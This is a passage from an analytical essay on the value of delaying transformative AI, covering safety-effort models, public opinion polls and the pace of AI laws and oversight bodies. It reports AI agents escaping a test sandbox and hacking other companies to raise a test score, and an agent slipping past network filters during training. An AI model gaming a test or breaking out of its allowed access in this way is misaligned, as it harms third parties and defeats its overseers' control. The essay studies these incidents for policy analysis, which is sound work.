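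These tests would still measure misbehaviour only in systems that people can safely study. To estimate how much halving this misbehaviour would reduce the chance of catastrophe, a forecaster also has to judge how much of that chance comes from failures that appear only once an AI is powerful enough to misbehave without being stopped.

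## Whether safety effort follows the calendar or visible AI progress

In the calculations so far, the safety field grows by some percentage each year, however fast AI advances. But people may join the field, fund it or vote for restrictions because of what they see AI do. Effort would then depend on *salience*, which is how visible AI's abilities and dangers are to the public, funders and governments. If it depends mostly on salience, slowing AI also slows the field's growth, and an extra year now adds only another year's work at today's level.

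### Two functions for effort

Let e(t) be the amount of safety work people do in year t, and E₀ the work they have already done. If transformative AI arrives after T more years, total effort by then is

E = E₀ + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T).

If safety effort e(t) depends only on the date, then e(t) = f(t). A year's delay then adds f(T+1), the work done in the year after the original arrival date T, no matter when the slowdown happened. If effort follows capability, then e(t) = g(C(t)), where C(t) is the capability of the best publicly visible systems in year t. A year's delay then adds g(c), where c is the capability level at which progress stalled.

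Suppose people have already done 400 units of safety work, will do 100 more in the coming year, and expect transformative AI in five years. If AI progresses normally, effort grows by 25% a year whether it follows the calendar or visible AI progress. People then do 100, 125, 156, 195 and 244 units over the five years, which brings the total to 1,221. The table shows, in percentage points, how four changes to the schedule alter the chance of avoiding catastrophe if each doubling of total effort raises that chance by five points.

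| Change | Effort follows the calendar | Effort follows capability |
|---|---|---|
| AI stands still for a year now | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| AI stands still for a year just before arrival | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Faster progress now brings arrival forward by a year | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Faster progress now costs a year, but slower progress later gives back half of it | −0.8 | +0.1 |

Under the capability function, a one-year pause in AI progress adds 100 units if it happens now and 244 if it happens in the fifth year, when alarming systems already exist. For the same reason, losing a year to faster early progress removes only 100 units. Under the calendar function, only the arrival date matters.

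The more strongly safety effort responds to AI capability, the bigger the gap between the value of an early extra year and a late one. If effort has been doubling with each year's worth of AI progress and continues to, an early extra year is worth 0.2 points and a late one is worth 2.9.

Even if safety effort follows visible AI progress, an extra early year still has some value because the existing researchers get another year to work. This matters most for research with many steps that must be done in order.

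### Christiano's argument and the replies

In 2023, Paul Christiano argued for something close to the capability function. He thought that policy responses depend largely on what AI systems can do, and that one extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier. He expected the value of a day to double several more times. Counting technical work too, he guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. That factor of two reflects both more people working on safety by then and more useful work from each person, because the relevant systems exist. Salience accounts only for the larger number of people.

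Christiano also thought that faster progress early on is partly offset later, because developers use up easy improvements that would otherwise have sped them up then. Speeding up AI by one day through better agents might add back half a day later, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9. If later time is worth twice as much, losing a year now and regaining half a year later leaves the total value unchanged. In the table, the result is a slight gain, because the fifth year contains 2.4 times as much work as the first.

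He wasn't recommending acceleration, and by 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful, though less so than many people assumed. In 2015 he had told Open Philanthropy that speeding up AI might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations made the overall effect on existential risk highly uncertain.

Christiano considered the objection that most of the valuable policy research comes from altruists who would work on AI risk however capable AI was, so effort would follow the calendar. He found this implausible because the quantity and quality of research had risen along with AI's capabilities. But they had also risen over time, so this correlation doesn't show whether effort follows AI progress or the calendar.

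*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that nobody can clear an overhang without discovering capabilities sooner, and that other developers then build on them. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people knew the technique for years before companies trained models to use it, and that gap slowed AI down considerably. Christiano answered that people adopted it once models were good enough to benefit. The two sides disagree about how much of the time lost to early acceleration is regained later. If none is, early acceleration is harmful on both functions, but less harmful on the capability function.

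*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, is the best-known case for trying to slow AI early. Grace considers the argument that people who can slow AI only a little should save their influence for later, when safety research is more effective. She found it plausible but knew of no decisive analysis. She also gave three reasons to gain time whenever possible. One year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. Relations between countries change often. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as when many people changed their minds about the coronavirus in February 2020, so one extra year might be enough to persuade people to grant several more.

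That last example fits the capability function better than the calendar one. People changed their minds in February 2020 because the virus was spreading, not because another month had gone by. An early slowdown would delay the comparable evidence about AI. But existing systems would still spread to new users, and people might grow more worried as they became familiar with them.

### From ChatGPT to the cooler year

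Opinion polls allow a partial test. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It had hardly moved by the 2022 survey, taken in mid-December, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It had risen 14 points by the 2023 survey, taken eight months after the release, from 31 July through the first week of August.

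ChatGPT does not account for all of this attention. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and about two weeks later well-known researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in AI development. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reports that the British government published a white paper on the day the article appeared, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". In Britain at least, the attention had not yet produced much political will.

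After that, concern stopped rising. Pew found 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, differences too small to be meaningful in surveys of this size. Over those years, AI improved enormously and became far more familiar. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half. Concern kept rising only among people under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among everyone else, it appears to have jumped once, when AI first became visible, and then levelled off instead of rising with time or with AI capability.

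Responses to a differently worded question show a different pattern, with concern falling and then returning. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The return probably had little to do with AI escaping control, since Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covered the result in late July 2026, only days after the first major break-in became public. Worry about jobs is a more likely reason, as the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year in the same survey. People who fear for their jobs may support slowing AI down, but it's less clear that this fear will bring money or researchers to alignment.

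Political support for AI safety also weakened in 2025. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety in January, which followed from an election rather than from developments in AI. But that autumn, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

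Research also kept growing in 2025, while Gallup's measure of concern was at its lowest. The number of safety papers at the largest machine-learning conferences doubled that year. Steady field-building could explain this, as could a delayed response to ChatGPT, since a researcher who changes subject takes a year or two to publish. Researchers may also have been reacting to capabilities that most of the public hadn't noticed.

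### The summer of 2026

Attention rose again in 2026 after a series of disclosures by AI companies, listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it called for a way to coordinate a global pause and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

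A week later, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories didn't want a pause but did want the option.

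The break-in affected people inside the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause model training. But a week is a short time for several rival companies to agree on a text, and the statement is mainly about AI that builds its own successors, not hacking. Anthropic had already complained in June that the world lacked tools for controlling the pace. The break-in may have mostly added signatures to a statement that people would have published anyway.

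Politicians and executives went further over the next two months. On 4 September, three state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" in a published letter (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The same month, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump resisted, fearing that China would gain an advantage.

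The public was worried by then, but much of that worry predated the incidents. In late September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. These levels are high, but they don't show that concern rose. Before the incidents, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* had found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

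Quinnipiac also repeated a question from its March poll and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed after six months that included all the main disclosures. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, gives a different impression. Both can be right, because someone may become more worried about rogue AI without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily life. Wording also matters a great deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when they can. A rise is therefore convincing only if the same pollster has asked the same question twice.

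### Other explanations

Steady organising could account for much of what looks like a reaction to AI progress. Grace published her essay three weeks after ChatGPT came out, but she had been discussing it with people for many months, so some safety researchers were already turning towards slowing AI down. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter earlier in 2026 against loosening limits on military AI. By July, staff therefore knew how to gather signatures across rival companies.

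AI progress can also fund safety work without causing alarm. A week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become very rich, were looking for philanthropic causes. If some of that money goes to safety, funding will rise because AI companies are valuable rather than because AI looks dangerous. This funding would still follow capability, and a slowdown that cut the companies' value would reduce it.

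Attention to safety may fade during a pause, when there are fewer new systems to alarm people. In the worked example, if effort during a late pause fell halfway back to today's level, the extra year would be worth 1.0 points instead of 1.3. But slow recruitment could keep effort growing during a late pause, even without AI progress. Getting from a fellowship application to a permanent job can take up to about two years, so people who applied because of the July break-in may not be working in the field until 2027 or 2028, and they would continue to arrive during the pause. If transformative AI arrives in 2027 without a pause, most of them will come too late.

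The most serious rival explanation is that attention to AI speeds up its development as much as it increases safety funding. A rough estimate from a comment exchange on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2–5%, which might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. This leaves out other ways ChatGPT may have accelerated AI, which could matter more.

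In the worked example, if attention raises safety effort by 25% for all the remaining years, the extra work outweighs the lost time unless AI arrives more than about eight months sooner. If attention doubles safety effort, that limit rises to about 22 months. An acceleration of one or two weeks is far below either limit. But the calculation counts only total effort, and any acceleration would hurt research that needs a long series of steps.

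Attention can also change how companies and countries race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* formally models what happens when rivals learn about each other's capabilities. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they discover that they are close. Revealing capabilities is more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. By the summer of 2026, American companies feared both that a small lead could matter a great deal and that Chinese models were catching up, which is the most worrying combination in the model. In those conditions, alarming disclosures may persuade governments that AI is too powerful to let a rival get it first.

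### What the record can separate

The polls count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which public concern rises in step with capability. Pew's figure stayed between 50% and 52% during three years of very fast AI progress. The hypothesis fits company staff and politicians better, since they reacted publicly within days or weeks of particular events. But a public reaction such as signing a letter takes only minutes and isn't yet safety work.

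The record can't show which function research effort itself follows, because the date and AI's capabilities have advanced together throughout. Finding out would require AI progress to stall visibly for a year or two, so that people could see whether recruitment and funding kept growing. No such stall has happened since ChatGPT. Someone who gives the two functions even odds should value an early year in the worked example at about 1.1 points and a late year at about 1.5.

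## How quickly laws, standards and oversight bodies mature

Researchers can use an extra year to do more research, but extra time for a legislature reduces AI risk mainly if the law takes effect before transformative AI arrives. A half-finished law protects almost nobody. The same is true of technical standards and of agencies that inspect AI companies. According to official records, these processes take from a few months for a voluntary promise to more than ten years for some treaties.

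### Seven years for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates, which reflect changes the EU made in July 2026.

| Date | What starts | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
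| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on certain uses of AI | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 5 years 7 months |
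| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

People can use general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, for many different tasks. The duties on their developers matter most for existential risk, because companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce dangers, including losing control of the model. High-risk systems are mostly ordinary products with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, so the delay to the high-risk rules is better evidence of how fast EU institutions work than of how much risk the Act removes.

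The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, but the voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance was late. According to the law firm Arendt, the Commission could have approved a code from 2 May 2025, but the code came out on 10 July, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate only on 1 August, the day before the duties began. The Commission could not enforce the duties for another year. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the explanatory site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

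### Late standards

The high-risk rules were delayed largely because the technical standards supporting them weren't ready. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement, such as managing quality, into procedures a company can follow. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirement.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2021, and the European Commission originally wanted the committee's standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026. They asked a small group of experts to complete the six most delayed drafts. They also planned to skip the final vote on drafts that did well in public consultation, and to leave any comments for the next version. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for agreement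 in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered.

One of these standards, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to the regulation database Digital Policy Alert, about five years after the committee began work. Once a standard is published, officials must still check whether it accurately reflects the law before it counts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

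The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months. In it, legislators blamed the late standards and the late creation of national authorities for making compliance harder than they had expected. The Commission had proposed the postponement in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The stand-alone rules were then 16 months away, compared with less than nine months when the Commission made its proposal.

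The same regulation weakened other parts of the Act. Companies previously had to ensure their staff understood AI, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission also lost its power to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU. A company that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that type without meeting them, provided the design doesn't change.

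Legislators strengthened other parts of the Act. They added the bans that begin in December 2026 and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The new bans will take effect about a year after the amending regulation was proposed, compared with almost four years for the Act's original bans. The EU can therefore act much faster when it is amending an existing law, whether to tighten the rules or postpone them.

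### State laws and voluntary promises

American states have moved faster than the EU, partly because they required less. In February 2024, a California senator introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it that September, then signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, a year later. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The process took 23 months, including the veto, and the final law relies more on transparency and less on direct controls on models than the original bill did.

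In New York, legislators introduced the RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, in March 2025. The governor signed it that December, and it was set to take effect in January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

Governments and companies can make voluntary arrangements much faster. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a scheme to test advanced models before release. By early August, the White House was reviewing the finished framework with four companies, which could submit models up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). But the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

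Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this.

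Trump named the leaders of a task force five days later, and the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force did plan a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents.

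The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. If the companies meet these deadlines, the main parts of the Accord will exist four months after they signed it.

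They made a similar promise three years earlier. In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that independent experts would carry out part of the security testing before each release (AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Companies have therefore moved towards external checks more slowly than the speed of the new promise suggests.

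Company safety frameworks also appear quickly and change easily. These documents name the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will use. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Developers can weaken these commitments without a legislature's approval, and they have the most reason to do so when competition is most intense.

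Governments can also reverse themselves. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and nine months later the White House reported that federal agencies had finished all the actions due by then on schedule (White House, 2024). But Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so if an extra year includes an election, governments can remove institutions during it as well as add them.

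### What nuclear safety took

Nuclear power has had far longer to build its institutions. In 1954, the US Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry. Congress later split up the agency, and the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975. The country had therefore allowed private reactors for two decades before it had a separate safety regulator.

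After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, countries agreed by September on a treaty to notify each other of nuclear accidents. It entered into force in October, six months after the explosion. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which commits countries to maintain an independent regulator and submit reports for other countries to review, did not enter into force until October 1996. It has no penalties for countries that fall short.

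| Process | Start and finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary testing framework | June to August 2026 | 2 months |
| White House Accord, up to minimum controls | September 2026 to January 2027 | 4 months |
| Treaty on notification of nuclear accidents | April to October 1986 | 6 months |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules | November 2025 to July 2026 | 8 months |
| New York's frontier AI law | March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 months |
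| California's frontier AI law, including the vetoed bill | February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 months |
| EU quality management standard for AI | 2021 to July 2026 | About 5 years |
| EU enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | April 2021 to August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | April 1986 to October 1996 | 10 years 6 months |

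These durations depend partly on the starting point. Those for the nuclear treaties start at an accident, and those for the laws start at a first bill or proposal, which leaves out years of earlier discussion. The order is still fairly clear. Promises take months, state laws about two years, and a large new regulatory system five years or more.

How much a measure demands seems to affect how quickly it is adopted as much as its legal form does. A treaty that only required countries to share information took less time than any of the AI statutes. After a serious AI accident, governments might agree on incident reporting within a year but would probably need much longer to agree on what makes a system safe to build. They can learn from an accident only if people survive it with their institutions intact.

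### Offices, staff and powers

An institution's opening date is a poor guide to when it can reduce risk, because the institution also needs skilled staff, access to the models, and some way to make a company change its plans.

The British government announced a task force in April 2023 and launched UK AISI out of it that November. The institute's first results from testing models were published in May 2024, about a year after the task force was announced. UK AISI is the largest of the government bodies McAleese counted, but it tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and cannot forbid a release.

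The United States announced a similar institute that November. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and ten months later the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gained access to the companies' models within a year, but it had only about ten people to use that access and no power to stop a launch.

The European AI Office has much stronger powers. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, it can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrections from their developers, and impose sanctions. In the July 2026 regulation, legislators urged the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, which suggests they were not confident it had enough. Enforcement began only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the office uses its powers against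 a large developer.

The important gap in the White House Accord is that hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee an audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' pledges remain voluntary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls for attention to who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the concern is reasonable. METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic allowed it, and an auditor may depend on the company that hires it for access and its next contract.

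If these bodies take a year or two to become useful after they open, the dates in the table are too early to use for estimating their effect on risk. An extra year could be worth more to an understaffed office that already has legal powers than to a legislature that has just started on a bill.

### When the extra year falls in the right place

Suppose a safety standard for frontier models will take exactly three more years to finish and will lower the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points, but only once it applies. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive during the third year, a one-year delay lets the standard take effect first and lowers the chance of catastrophe by the full six points. The delay adds nothing if transformative AI would arrive in the first two years, because the standard would still come too late, or after the third year, because the standard would already be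 in place.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a forecaster has to average over possible dates. The probabilities below are invented. The other columns show how many points of risk a delay removes through this standard alone.

| Arrival without a delay | Probability | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Second year | 25% | 0 | 6 | 6 |
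| Third year | 15% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth year or later | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

The first extra year is worth 0.9 points, the second adds 1.5 and the third adds 1.8. A fourth would add nothing, because by then the standard is in place whenever AI arrives. So each year of a three-year delay is worth more than the one before, whereas logarithmic returns imply the opposite for a research field of constant size. But this pattern depends on the forecast. If arrival were most likely in the third year and least likely in the first, the first extra year would be worth the most.

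The calculation assumes that the committee keeps working at the same pace during the delay. If the committee takes an extra year because AI seems less urgent, the one-year delay to AI brings no safety benefit through this standard. This is a realistic worry, since legislators postponed the EU's high-risk rules by at least a year. A late standard also increases risk when AI isn't delayed. If there is a 10% chance that AI arrives in the fourth year, a standard that takes four years instead of three raises the average risk by 0.6 points.

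In real institutions, the value of a year is less uneven, partly because unfinished work can be useful. Suppose companies start following a draft after two years, which gives them two of the six points, and the final standard adds the other four. A one-year delay is then worth 1.1 points instead of 0.9, because it also helps if AI would have arrived in the second year.

Nobody knows exactly how long a standard will take. If it is equally likely to take two, three or four years, and AI would arrive during the third year, a one-year delay makes a difference only if the standard takes three years. The delay is worth six points in that case, which has a one-in-three chance, so it is worth two points on average.

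Having many institutions spreads out the value of an extra year further if they finish at different times. But often one can't finish until another does. The late European standards delayed the law that relied on them, and inspectors can't enforce a requirement before it applies. One slow committee can therefore make an extra year much less valuable for everyone who needs its work.

The EU AI Act's timetable illustrates what one extra year would bring. If transformative AI were due in mid-2027, a delay until mid-2028 would give the Act time to cover older general-purpose models and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems time to take effect. The rules for AI inside products would start a few weeks after the delay ended. The Commission's full review of the Act would come more than a year later, in August 2029 according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. Companies would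 face more enforcement during the extra year, but legislators had mostly written the rules before 2024.

### Whether institutions set the pace

The argument so far treats AI's arrival and institutional change as independent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that institutional change largely controls how soon AI transforms society. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change". For example, a model might design a promising drug in a day, but doctors would still have to wait for clinical trials before prescribing it.

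On this view, a very capable model is not transformative AI in the sense used here until the world has changed on the scale of the industrial revolution. Institutions would have time to adapt between the model's appearance and its largest effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger version of this claim, that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention. If they are right, an extra year before the invention adds little to the time regulators already have.

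Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing change can provide valuable time, which they want governments to use for serious reform. But they warn against protecting existing institutions for their own sake. They favour a wide range of defences in addition to aligning the models, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI.

If AI causes harm mainly after hospitals, banks and power companies adopt it, slow adoption gives regulators years to respond. But a developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it to anyone, and slow adoption would not hold back an AI that escaped control at that stage. The break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests. The institutions relevant to this danger are those with access to models inside the company before release. An extra year could matter a great deal to them, even if Kapoor and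 colleagues are right about the rest of the economy.

### Rules for the wrong systems

Legislators who start early may also write rules for the wrong kind of AI. This is an example of what Ord called nearsightedness, the difficulty of knowing what will help against a distant danger. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added those rules during the negotiations. If they had finished the law in 2022, it would have applied sooner but lacked separate rules for the models that now matter most for existential risk.

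Lawmakers have also already had to update the finished law. They justified the new bans in the July 2026 regulation by citing technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of AI to make intimate images without consent. It can be harder to notice that a law is out of date when it relies on a technical measure. California's law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law won't cover them until someone changes the threshold.

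A legislature that waited for the decisive systems before starting any work would avoid some of these mistakes, but it would probably finish too late. Even California's narrow law took almost two years. If a law set up a capable regulator early and let it revise the technical requirements later, the regulator would need less time to act once those systems exist. The EU already has part of this arrangement, because the Commission can update some provisions of the Act without a new law.

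An extra year is more useful for passing the basic law, hiring inspectors and securing access to models if it comes early, and for deciding what the inspectors should look for if it comes late. A late year loses most of its value if nobody has done the earlier work. A regulator with staff and legal powers could rewrite a testing requirement in a few months, whereas a country without such a regulator might spend the whole year deciding which ministry should be in charge.

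## How the way AI is delayed changes what the year buys

Transformative AI could arrive a year late because a company held back a finished model, because a government limited training runs, or because investors ran out of money. Safety researchers would get twelve extra months in each case, but those months would be far more useful in some cases than in others. The time is most useful if researchers can still use strong models and plenty of computing power, if rival developers stop too, if unused chips and algorithms don't pile up, and if the delay comes late in development.

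Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one developer can exercise alone, from collective restraint, in which several developers slow down by agreement or because a government requires it. A delay caused by a slump or a war is neither, because it isn't a deliberate safety measure. The table gives rough judgements about typical cases.

| Cause of delay | Safety researchers' access to models and computing power | Do rivals stop? | Overhang | When the time falls |
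|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer spends its lead | Good, unless it shuts the models down | No | Small | Late |
| Domestic rules | Good, if the rules allow safety research | Only at home | Grows with the length of the delay | Late, if tied to capability |
| Verified international slowdown | Depends on what the agreement permits | Mostly | Large, if chips or algorithms keep improving | Early or late |
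| Chip limits on one country | Worse there, unchanged elsewhere | Only that country slows | Better algorithms | Builds up gradually |
| Slump | Worse, because funding falls | Mostly | Idle chips and better algorithms | Any time |
| War | Poor outside military programmes | Unevenly | Hard to predict | Any time |

### A company that stops alone

Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer slows down while it is ahead. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. That also limits the delay to the length of the lead. If a developer with a three-month lead stops for a year, a rival builds transformative AI at most three months later than the developer would have. Bostrom thinks the current lead is only a few months and that it isn't clear who holds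 it.

If a developer that isn't ahead stops, transformative AI may not arrive any later. Carlsmith calls this "dropping out of the race" and thinks it can still do some good, because the developer can put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold after the two weeks. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute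 cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 20 September, an agent in another training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm the repair and test the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

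The September pause was worth very little as a delay. If a year is worth 1.6 percentage points, the figure for a field growing by 25% annually, eleven days are worth 0.05 points. The pause probably delayed arrival by less than eleven days, because rivals kept working. The repairs may have been worth more than the time. OpenAI would probably have made some of them without pausing, but it would have been training its strongest models behind a faulty barrier in the meantime.

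The pause also interrupted the safety work that makes a late year valuable. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its best models, so its safety researchers couldn't run many of the experiments that most require those models. In August, the company moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems before other work, which limited the loss. A developer that built such systems before it needed to pause could keep its safety researchers working throughout the pause.

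### Rules for every company in a country

OpenAI's leaders said the September pause had "a real competitive cost". Before it began, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In October, Altman took employees through three proposals from the industry, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted a "reality check" about how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

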